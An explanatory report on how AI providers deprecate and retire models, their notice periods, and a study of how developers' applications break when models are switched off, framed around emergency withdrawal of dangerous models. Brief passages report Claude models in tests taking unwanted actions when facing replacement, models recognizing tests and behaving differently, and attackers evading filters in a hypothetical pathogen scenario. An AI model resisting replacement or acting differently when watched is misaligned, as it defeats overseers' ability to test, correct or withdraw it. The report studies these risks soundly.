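# Retiring AI models that people and businesses depend on

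## What does it mean to retire an AI model, and why does dependence matter?

Retiring an AI model means ending its ordinary availability. The company that runs the model sets a date from which its servers stop accepting requests for it, and customers have to use another model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, release new models several times a year and shut old ones down on a published schedule.

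By the time a developer retires an AI model, people and businesses usually depend on it. Businesses have written software that sends it requests, some have tested and approved procedures that partly rely on it, and some users think of it as a companion. Ordinarily, this dependence makes retirement inconvenient and expensive. It becomes a safety problem if a model turns out to be dangerous after release and its developer wants to withdraw it quickly, because the disruption to everyone who relies on it is a reason to hesitate.

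### How a request reaches a model

A business with no AI model of its own can offer an app that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. When a user uploads a picture, the software of this business, the *deployer*, adds written instructions and sends both to a *provider*, a company that develops a model and offers access to it. The request goes through the provider's *API* (application programming interface), the channel through which outside software reaches a hosted model. It specifies which model should answer and includes a key that identifies the deployer's account. The provider's router passes the request to machines running that model, and safety classifiers (programs that look for dangerous content) may screen it. The answer then travels back through the deployer's software to the user.

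This chain can be broken in several places. The deployer can switch to a different model or close the app. The provider can block one account, cap the number of requests or filter the answers. It can also stop accepting the model's name, which cuts off everybody at once, or, in the extreme, cut power to the machines or destroy the stored model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out this range as part of a plan for responding to dangerous models already in use. The user can only stop using the app.

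When a model is retired, requests that use its name normally stop working. A request for a retired Claude model returns a 404 error, the standard web code for "not found", according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. What the user sees depends on how the deployer's software handles the error. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how open-source projects coped with retirements, describes a breed-identification feature that hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

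When a provider shuts down a model, some copies may still be available. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models, and Anthropic lets them set the retirement dates on the services they operate themselves. OpenAI's *Models* lists "open-weight" models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, alongside its hosted ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and O'Brien and colleagues consider access restrictions on such models largely unenforceable.

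### Weights, versions and shutdown dates

A trained model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. A provider of hosted models keeps the weights and sells only the model's answers.

Providers revise their models, so a deployer has to choose how precisely to name the one it wants. A *snapshot* is a fixed version, often with a date in its name. An *alias* is a general name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page, for example, lists the alias "gpt-5.5" and the snapshot "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". If a deployer uses an alias, the model behind it can change even though the deployer's code hasn't. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot, and it recommended specific versions for software in live use, according to Anthropic's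 *The next generation of Claude Models*. A deployer that names a snapshot keeps the same model until the provider retires it.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Even a snapshot doesn't guarantee identical behavior. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises constant weights for each model name, but warns that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as the router and the safety classifiers, occasionally cause small differences.

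Some deployers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. The fine-tuned version still depends on the provider's base model, and OpenAI shuts down both on the same day, so the deployer loses its own work as well as the provider's model. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer urged the company to keep the old models available, especially the fine-tuned ones, because of the time users had put into them.

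*Deprecation* is a provider's announcement that it will retire a model. The model still works until the retirement date. For instance, Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026, and set its retirement for January 22, 2027. The time between the two dates is the *notice period*, which ranges from two weeks to a year depending on the provider and the product.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore switch a retired Claude model back on, and it hopes to make past models available one day. OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

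### Routine retirement and withdrawal for cause

Providers usually retire a model because they have a better one and don't want to keep paying for the old one, not because they have discovered a new danger. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, so each old model takes up capacity that a new one could use.

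As a result, models don't last long. Kim cites trackers that put the typical lifespan at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. Published dates for some prominent models suggest slightly longer lifespans. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, and GPT-5 will have lasted sixteen months when OpenAI shuts it down on December 11, 2026.

Routine retirement poses a safety risk. In tests, some Claude models took actions their developers did not want when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic cites this as one reason to handle retirements more carefully, along with the loss to researchers and to users who value a particular model. It adds, more speculatively, that the models themselves might have preferences that matter morally.

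*Withdrawal for cause* is the removal of a model because it is harmful or misaligned (acting on aims its developers did not intend). There are few precedents. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model that sits inside many other products. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its widely used GPT-4o model that had produced overly flattering answers. But OpenAI kept the model itself in service.

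Routine retirements and retirements of dangerous models overlap somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the successors of retired models as safer as well as more capable, so a routine retirement can also remove a weakness, though slowly. The practical difference is that a provider chooses the date of a routine retirement and can postpone it, as Google did in 2026 when it moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1. With a dangerous model, the provider has to act when somebody finds the danger, whether or not customers are ready.

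### Why safety may depend on withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that developers can find every serious flaw before releasing a model. Developers' methods for assessing risk are immature, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. Some dangers arise only when a model interacts with the outside world, such as other software or inventive criminals. Some harms take time to build up. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Some models can already tell testing from real use and adjust their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

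A model can also become more dangerous after it passes its tests. Users may connect it to new tools, or researchers may find a better way to prompt it, and it can then do things that nobody assessed.

Once such a model is in use, its provider can try something milder than removal, such as a filter. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters fail. Attackers learn to get past them faster than the company can repair them, and the model starts giving out instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The company considers limiting access to trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. The scenario is invented, but it shows why withdrawal matters. It is the option left when the flaw is in the model itself and the safeguards around it fail.

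Shutting down a model suddenly is difficult because it can break customers' applications and send those customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues think it could also lead to deaths in certain industries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns of major disruption if a provider shuts a model down naively, and calls for methods of limiting that disruption. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the potential harm grows over time, as more people adopt the model and put it to more sensitive uses. This reasoning is based on how businesses work, and nobody has measured the damage from an emergency withdrawal of a widely used model.

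### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

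Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded gasoline. Decades later everybody could see the problems, but by then change was hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces the difficulty to interdependence: other technologies have grown up around the established one, so changing it means changing them too. This is a real dilemma, rather than bad luck with timing, because the same process produces both the knowledge and the rigidity. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later legal treatment, explains that harms become visible only as a technology spreads and becomes part of social and economic life.

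Collingridge advised keeping other options open and preferring "corrigible" decisions, meaning those whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money. Deciding how much to spend on it requires estimating how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held that nobody can do early on. Croy also thinks the dilemma exaggerates the choice between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict the car's.

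Both points apply to AI models. A provider deciding how much to spend on making its models easy to withdraw has to guess how likely a dangerous flaw is, but every routine retirement gives it some evidence of what breaks when a model is withdrawn.

A hosted model is also easier to control than the car, because its provider can stop answering requests for it within moments, while nobody could switch off all the world's cars. Any delay comes from deciding whether to do it. Shutting down a model mostly harms people other than the provider, and how much it harms them depends on how they rely on the model.

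### Three kinds of dependence

The simplest kind of dependence is software that calls the model. For example, the developer of the dog-breed app wrote a model's name into the code, and the feature stopped working when that name did. This can happen without anyone being fond of the model or even knowing it is there.

Work that depends on people having approved a model's use can stop even when the software runs perfectly. Suppose an insurer has tested an assistant that explains policy terms to customers, and its compliance department has signed off on the results. Those results describe the old model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a guide to testing business AI systems, that a company has to re-evaluate its instructions to a model whenever the model changes, and that providers change and retire models on timelines outside the developer's control. The insurer may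 be able to switch models in an afternoon but need much longer before it can responsibly let customers use the new one.

Some people also become attached to a model. Researchers call this *relational attachment* and distinguish it from *instrumental dependence*, which is reliance on a model for getting things done, though one person can have both. Someone who has talked to the same model every evening for a year may not regard a more capable one as a replacement. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users objected strongly enough that the company brought it back for six months. Wu analyzed 61,846 public posts from the resulting campaign and found that users' reasons included the value of a relationship formed over long use. The posts came from people who had already joined the protest, so they show what attached users care about but not how common attachment is.

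Most evidence about these dependencies comes from routine retirements. Kim's study matched 5,139 code changes to official retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those retirements were scheduled, and the provider had usually named a successor. In an emergency, users might get neither a warning nor a successor. If the provider suspects that its other models share the flaw, it may have to withdraw those too, leaving users without the obvious fallback.

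The case for applying lessons from routine retirements to emergencies is fairly strong for software. Several developers in Kim's sample learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail, so they experienced it much as they would an unannounced withdrawal. Deployers who did have warning would presumably do worse without it, so evidence from routine retirements probably understates the disruption an emergency would cause. The reaction of attached users is harder to predict. People who fought to keep a model they thought harmless might give it up if they learned it was dangerous, or they might not believe the provider.

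## How much notice do providers give, and when can they give less?

How much notice deployers get before a model is retired depends mainly on the provider. For ordinary models on their own APIs, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice and Anthropic at least 60 days. Google states no minimum.

OpenAI's notice period depends on the type of model. It gives six months for models it calls "generally available" and three months for image generators and specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding. It may give only two weeks for a model with "preview" in its name, so it advises businesses not to use previews for critical work unless they can switch models quickly. Anthropic gives 60 days for every publicly released model. Google promises at least two weeks for previews but promises no minimum for the "stable" models it recommends for most live software.

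| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 6 months | 60 days | No stated minimum |
| Specialized variants | 3 months (also image generators) | 60 days | No stated minimum |
| Previews | As little as 2 weeks | 60 days if publicly released | 2 weeks |
| How customers hear | Email to active users; deprecations page; a date field in the API | Email to active users of the Claude API; deprecations page | Release notes; deprecations page; email before breaking changes to a "latest" alias |
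| Date published before deprecation | No | Earliest possible date | For some models, though Google has moved or removed dates |
| Exception to the notice rule | Safety or compliance | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic sets a model's earliest possible retirement date a year after its release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will stay available until at least November 9, 2027. *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, an Anthropic help page for users, says that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. Deployers therefore have a rough idea of a model's lifespan long before the formal notice. But the date is only a lower bound. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on October 15, 2026, and was still active in early December. Because the date has passed, Anthropic can now retire the model at any time with 60 days' notice.

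Notices don't always reach the right people or list the right models. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves rather than rely on an email. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a list of 29 models it planned to shut down, then had to correct a mistake about another model it was keeping. Developers in the *Deprecation notice* thread pointed out that the list also gave an October shutdown date for a model that had already been shut down in March. One text-to-speech snapshot disappeared from the official list and then came back. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule as of summer 2026, lists that snapshot among the models shut down in July, but in the current schedule it runs until January 2027. OpenAI now also provides shutdown dates through the API, so a deployer's software can check them automatically.

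### What the safety exception permits

OpenAI's minimum periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The exception covers every class of model and sets no minimum notice, so OpenAI could shut down a dangerous model on the day it discovered the danger. OpenAI doesn't define "safety" or "compliance" and doesn't promise to justify its decision. The exception would presumably cover a model that gave out instructions for making a pathogen, or one that a court had ordered OpenAI to remove.

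In the summer OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November. The company still promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation, but it could do so at the moment of shutdown. It doesn't attribute any of the retirements it listed for 2025 and 2026 to safety or compliance, so they don't show how it would use the exception.

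Anthropic states its 60-day notice rule without exceptions. Taken literally, the rule would require Anthropic to keep a dangerous model running for two months after deciding to retire it. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since the rule is written for planned retirements. But a deployer who plans only around the published rule won't be ready for a faster retirement.

Google has less need for an exception because it promises little notice. In its general terms of service, Google (2024) promises reasonable advance notice before it stops offering a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse, responding to legal requirements or dealing with security problems. It isn't clear that this promise covers Gemini models, since Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) require developers to accept separate terms for its APIs. ConductAtlas, which monitors changes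 to companies' terms, interprets the Gemini terms as letting Google remove features with no guaranteed minimum notice.

Notice rules are therefore unlikely to delay an emergency withdrawal by OpenAI or Google, and would delay one by Anthropic only if it followed its rules exactly as written. They probably have more effect on how prepared customers are for such a withdrawal. A business that has always had six months to change models may have no procedure for doing it in a day.

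### Promises and practice

The table below compares the notice providers gave in 2025 and 2026 with the minimum under their current rules. Notice is the number of days from the announcement to the date the model stopped, or will stop, answering requests.

| Model | Announced | Shutdown | Days | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| o1-mini | Apr 28, 2025 | Oct 27, 2025 | 182 | 6 months |
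| GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex and other variants | Apr 22, 2026 | Jul 23, 2026 | 92 | 3 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and others | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 182 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
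| Claude Opus 3 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 189 | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Aug 13, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | 76 | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 62 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 | 60 | 60 days |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 18, 2026 | Jun 1, 2026 | 103 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Feb 26, 2026 | Mar 9, 2026 | 11 | 2 weeks |
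| Veo 2 and Veo 3 (video) | Jun 15, 2026 | Jun 30, 2026 | 15 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 (rerouted) | 0 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Nov 2, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 (rerouted) | 29 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 (rerouted) | 14 | None |

OpenAI usually gives little more than its minimum notice. The main exception is a group of very old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which got just over a year. Anthropic used to give more notice than its rule required. In the first half of 2025 it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but it gave 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026.

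A provider can change its recommended replacement during a long notice period. In the summer OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A deployer that started testing promptly would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended as the replacement when GPT-5 shut down.

Google's practice is the hardest to predict. In *Model deprecations and replacements*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer called Greg_G worried that Gemini 2.0 Flash might be retired only months after the launch of an app built on it. Someone replied that stable models have a "strict 12-month lifecycle", which implied retirement in February 2026. When Google moved the date from March to June, a developer asked in another thread, *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, whether this was a real extension or a documentation error.

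Newer models were available for much less time. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day, with no earlier warning in its release notes. It did the same to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been available for less than five months.

This *rerouting* is less disruptive than an ordinary shutdown in one respect, because the old model name still works and the deployer's application gets an answer from a different model, at that model's price, instead of an error. But a deployer who misses the announcement may not notice the change. Some old requests may also fail. When Google announced that it would reroute Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it warned that the newer model no longer supported some of the old settings, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates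 & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's announcements.

The retirement of Gemini 2.5 shows how a postponement can leave developers with less warning. Google had published shutdown dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but removed them on August 3, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On its cloud platform, which has a separate calendar, Google had set the date at October 16. On September 18, Google restricted the models to people who had already used them, and said that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On November 2, 45 days later, it gave developers 29 days' notice of the shutdown. Developers had the models for longer than the cloud calendar would have allowed, but anyone who had stopped preparing when the dates were removed had only those 29 days to finish.

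Providers can also change how much notice they promise. In an earlier version of its model guide, Google promised to email developers two weeks before any change to the model behind a "latest" alias. Since July 2026 it has promised this only for breaking changes, those that could stop existing software from working. In the summer, OpenAI's class of models with three months' notice didn't include image generators, and the company had given GPT Image 1.5 six months. By November it had added image generators to the class, and on November 10 it announced that GPT Image 2 would shut down in 92 days.

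### The dispute over January 2027

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. That is 92 days' notice, but the rule for generally available models is at least six months.

OpenAI's exceptions don't obviously explain the difference. Its examples of specialized variants are models for chat, coding and in-depth research, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models. It might count the "mini" versions as variants, but it gave GPT-5 mini the full six months. It also hasn't cited safety or compliance on its schedule. The decision looks stranger because GPT-5.3 Codex got six months, even though OpenAI names it as an example of the three-month class and one developer had predicted that it would go next "with short notice".

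OpenAI may have treated at least one other model the same way. It gave 97 days' notice for tts-1, which turns text into speech, but 184 days for whisper-1, which turns speech into text. OpenAI's notice rule doesn't mention speech models, so it is hard to tell whether the rule required more notice for tts-1.

Developers noticed the shortfall. One started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum with a title complaining that the January shutdown came "without required notice". By late November about 200 people had viewed the thread, but nobody had replied. In another thread, a developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a replacement that behaved like it. These two threads don't show how many businesses the shorter notice harmed.

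The timing was awkward for anyone who had just moved from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 mini. Nano shut down on October 23, and mini would have been a natural replacement because it was closely related and had no shutdown date until nine days before that. A deployer that chose mini would have to move again within 83 days. OpenAI had recommended a newer model, but preferring the smallest possible change is a reasonable way to avoid breaking an application.

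The three months were still generous by the standards of ChatGPT, where OpenAI (2026) had removed GPT-4o in February with 15 days' notice.

### Why providers retire models at all

Anthropic retires models mainly to free capacity, because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A hosted model can answer promptly only if its weights are already loaded into the memory of specialized chips, and chips holding one model's weights can't be used for another model at the same time. The provider also needs spare capacity for each model in case requests surge, so a model with few users is expensive for the amount of work it does. Engineers also have to keep every model working when they change the systems around it.

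A provider that releases *r* models a year and keeps each of them for *L* years will eventually serve about *r* × *L* models at once. In early December 2026, Anthropic had 18 models in service, 16 of which had come out that year. At that pace, keeping every model for three years would mean serving nearly 50.

Google's restriction on Gemini 2.5 supports the capacity explanation, since the company said it was trying to preserve enough capacity for existing users and new applications. OpenAI has emphasized other reasons. It attributed the shutdowns it announced in April 2026 to reliability and simpler model selection for developers. It attributed earlier ones partly to declining use. One developer replied in *Deprecation notice* that simpler selection was no reason to remove models that people had depended on for years. Another was inclined to switch to a competitor or an open model rather than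 fine-tune with OpenAI again.

Serving costs explain why providers retire models but not why they give short notice, since longer notice uses more capacity only if it delays the shutdown. OpenAI could have announced in July 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, and it would have kept its six-month promise without running them any longer. Announcing early does reduce a provider's flexibility, because it has to commit to a date before it knows how popular its next models will be or how many chips it will have to run them on.

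## What happens to applications when their model is switched off?

When a provider switches off a model, some applications that use it stop working, and their developers usually replace the model only after the shutdown. Most of the evidence comes from Kim's study of open-source projects. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after its announcement.

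### How Kim found the migrations

Developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, save each change to their code as a *commit*, with a date and usually a short message. Kim searched these messages with 22 queries that combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "model_not_found". After removing duplicates and copied projects, Kim had 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026.

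Kim then compiled 46 retirements from the official pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim matched a commit to a retirement if its message named the model and included a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Many of these candidates were moves *to* the model that was later retired, such as an upgrade from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash when 2.0 Flash was new. Removing them cut the candidates by a third and left 5,139 commits. Of those, 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down, and Kim could determine whether a developer was late only for these.

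Two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently checked a sample of 300 commits, 50 from before a shutdown and 50 from after one for each provider. They answered six questions about each commit, including whether it was a genuine migration and whether anything had broken. They agreed closely on five of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.95 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

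Both researchers accepted only 62% of the commits as genuine migrations. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models, edits to documentation, and unrelated changes that mentioned a model's name. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so they made developers look more punctual than they were. Without correction, 72% of the commits were late. Kim weighted each group by its share of genuine migrations, which raised the estimate to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

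### How many of the late migrations were repairs?

A late migration doesn't prove that an application broke. The two researchers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to software in live use. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of anything breaking, and 14% just tidied lists of models. Some developers may have stopped using the model in time and cleaned up the code later, and others may not have been running the application at all.

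About a third of genuine migrations (40% of 82%) appear to have been repairs made after a shutdown. This is a better estimate of breakage than the headline figure, but it may be too low because developers don't always record what went wrong.

Kim's sampling method probably also inflates the late share. A developer who upgrades because a newer model is better has no reason to mention that the old one is due to retire, so the search would often miss that commit. Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so a company that moves to each new model as soon as it comes out would hardly appear in the data. But the data also leaves out developers who gave up on a project when its model disappeared, which is arguably the worst outcome.

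Open-source projects also differ from businesses. Many are hobbies or demonstrations, and a company with paying customers has more reason to read its provider's emails. Kim found no sign that popular projects do better. After Kim removed model catalogues and similar projects, the late share was 80% to 82% at every level of popularity. But popularity on GitHub is a poor proxy for having engineers on call, so this doesn't show how businesses perform.

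Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late in the first retirement, and the same share were late in subsequent ones. Fixes came sooner after the first retirement, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large improvement.

### What failure looks like

The simplest failure is an error that stops a feature. One application in Kim's sample drafted outreach messages. After its model was retired, the first step still worked, but every draft failed with a 404 error. This is disruptive, but at least somebody is likely to notice.

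*Silent failure* is harder to detect. Developers often write an *exception handler*, code that catches an error so the rest of the program can keep running. This is sensible if the model is unavailable for a few seconds, but after a retirement the error is permanent and the handler keeps hiding it. The researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). Some applications showed users an apologetic chat message, and others returned an empty result or switched to a demonstration mode.

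The most misleading case was the dog-breed app that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. After Gemini 2.0 Flash was shut down, another project's AI analysis failed for weeks before the developer found out. The true rate of silent failure is probably above 8%, since unnoticed failures don't lead to commits.

Withdrawing a dangerous model in an emergency could create a different hazard if applications that depend on it fail silently. If a medical app's error handler returns a fixed answer when the model is unavailable, users may be worse off than if the app had crashed.

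An application can still fail after its developer switches to the replacement model, because newer models may reject settings that the old one accepted, such as the old name for the limit on an answer's length. About 7.5% of the matched commits mention changes to such settings.

Rerouted requests can fail for the same reason, as Google warned in the case of Gemini 2.5. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) says rerouting is worse than a shutdown because a shutdown is at least obvious on the first day. That seems too harsh for applications that work well with the new model, but Firerun is right that phone apps are especially exposed. Old settings written into an app stay on each phone until its owner installs an update, so the developer can't repair every copy at once.

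Some breakage around a retirement has causes other than the shutdown. The researchers found signs of breakage in 63% of genuine late migrations from Anthropic's models, but also in 42% of those made *before* the shutdown date. Other problems must explain the early cases, and they probably explain some of the late ones too. A developer of a business chat application describes one possible cause in *Gemini model lifecycle is incompatible with production workloads, reconsidering provider choice* (2026). "Service unavailable" errors began to rise in early May 2026, around the time Google announced that the application's preview model would shut down on May 25. The developer blamed the changeover, but the timing could have been a coincidence.

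### Outages at businesses

Claras, an Australian company, makes software that listens to financial advisers' meetings and writes the notes they need for compliance, according to *claras ai*, its entry in a government directory. On June 16, 2026, its transcription, file notes and document features began to perform badly. Pingoru's *Claras incident* (2026), a record of the company's status notices, shows that the problem lasted 22 hours and 35 minutes and that Claras blamed it on an AI provider retiring models the day before. Claras didn't name the provider, but it was probably Anthropic, which retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on June 15 after 62 days' notice. The features stayed online, and the record classes the incident as minor.

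Retiring a model can also affect the customers of businesses that use it. Soracom lets its customers build automated apps with steps performed by AI. When Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, Soracom disabled the steps that used it, and customers who had chosen that model had to pick another (Soracom, 2026). These customers had no direct relationship with Google, so they depended on Soracom to tell them about the retirement.

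In July 2026 Google accidentally switched off its Gemini 2.5 models about three months before the date in its documentation. This was the closest thing to a test of withdrawing a model without notice. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that an application was completely offline, and another reported a "massive production outage". A student's thesis project also stopped working. In a second thread, *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*, someone from Google apologized for a configuration error and said the fix would take about 45 minutes to reach every region.

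The posts show that some live applications had no working fallback, but not how many businesses the accident affected or what it cost them. Google could end the disruption by turning the models back on. If it had removed them for being dangerous, it couldn't responsibly have done that, and every customer would have had to find its own solution.

### Does longer notice help?

Late migrations were least common when developers had a year's notice. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, about 13% of migrations were late.

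The table shows the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements with at least 20 commits. Its percentages are uncorrected.

| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Commits | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 53 | 98% |
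| DALL-E 2 and 3 (images) | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim summarized the relationship with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the odds of an outcome change with some other quantity. The odds of a late migration are the number of late migrations divided by the number of punctual ones. Kim's coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.36, which means:

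odds of late migration = constant × (days of notice)^−1.36

Doubling the notice multiplies the odds of being late by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. With Anthropic's 60 days' notice, 89% of developers were late, which gives odds of 89 to 11, or about 8.1. If Anthropic had given 180 days, the odds would have been multiplied by 3^−1.36, or about 0.22, which brings them down to 1.8. That is a late share of 1.8 / 2.8, or about 64%, so even on this estimate most developers would still have been late.

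The table suggests that the formula is too optimistic about six months' notice. Four of OpenAI's retirements came with 179 to 183 days' notice, and about 81% of the 264 related commits were late. The formula is too pessimistic about a full year's notice. It predicts that about 41% of commits would be late, but only about 13% were for the Assistants API. Using Kim's uncorrected coefficient and percentages throughout doesn't fix either error, because the predictions become 54% for six months and 28% for a year.

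Much of the apparent benefit of notice therefore comes from the Assistants API, which isn't a model. Moving away from it meant rewriting part of an application instead of changing a model name, and Kim acknowledges that this may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Without the Assistants API, the uncorrected late share falls only from 86% for Anthropic's notices to 81% for OpenAI's six-month ones, and that small difference could reflect the two companies' customers instead of their notice periods. Kim's analysis also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it counts each project as separate evidence. All the projects affected by one retirement had the same notice, so there are only about a dozen retirements to compare. Across them, the correlation between longer notice and fewer late migrations falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* =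 0.06).

Keeping to a shutdown date may matter as well as announcing it early. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. After Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down, they made only 1.3 times as many. Google had postponed that shutdown from March to June, and developers moved away at 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. Kim can't tell whether they had stopped taking the date seriously, Google's shutdown was gradual, or these projects didn't depend on the model very much.

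Some obstacles have little to do with the length of the notice. Some developers never see the emailed warning because a contractor set up the account, and others misunderstand it. In *Clarification needed*, a developer whose product sorts large volumes of text with GPT-5 mini asked whether OpenAI was retiring only the dated snapshot or the general name as well. The general name was an alias for the same snapshot, so switching to it would not have helped. The recommended replacement also cost more, which gave the developer a reason to delay.

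OpenAI gave 184 days' notice before shutting down GPT-4, o1 and several other models on October 23, 2026. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that the shutdown went ahead. It may be a better test of six months' notice, but it happened too late for Kim to include.

### Repairs after a withdrawal without notice

Kim's formula can't describe a withdrawal with no notice. In one such case, announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of a government order. Every migration is late when developers get no notice, so what matters is how quickly they can repair their applications.

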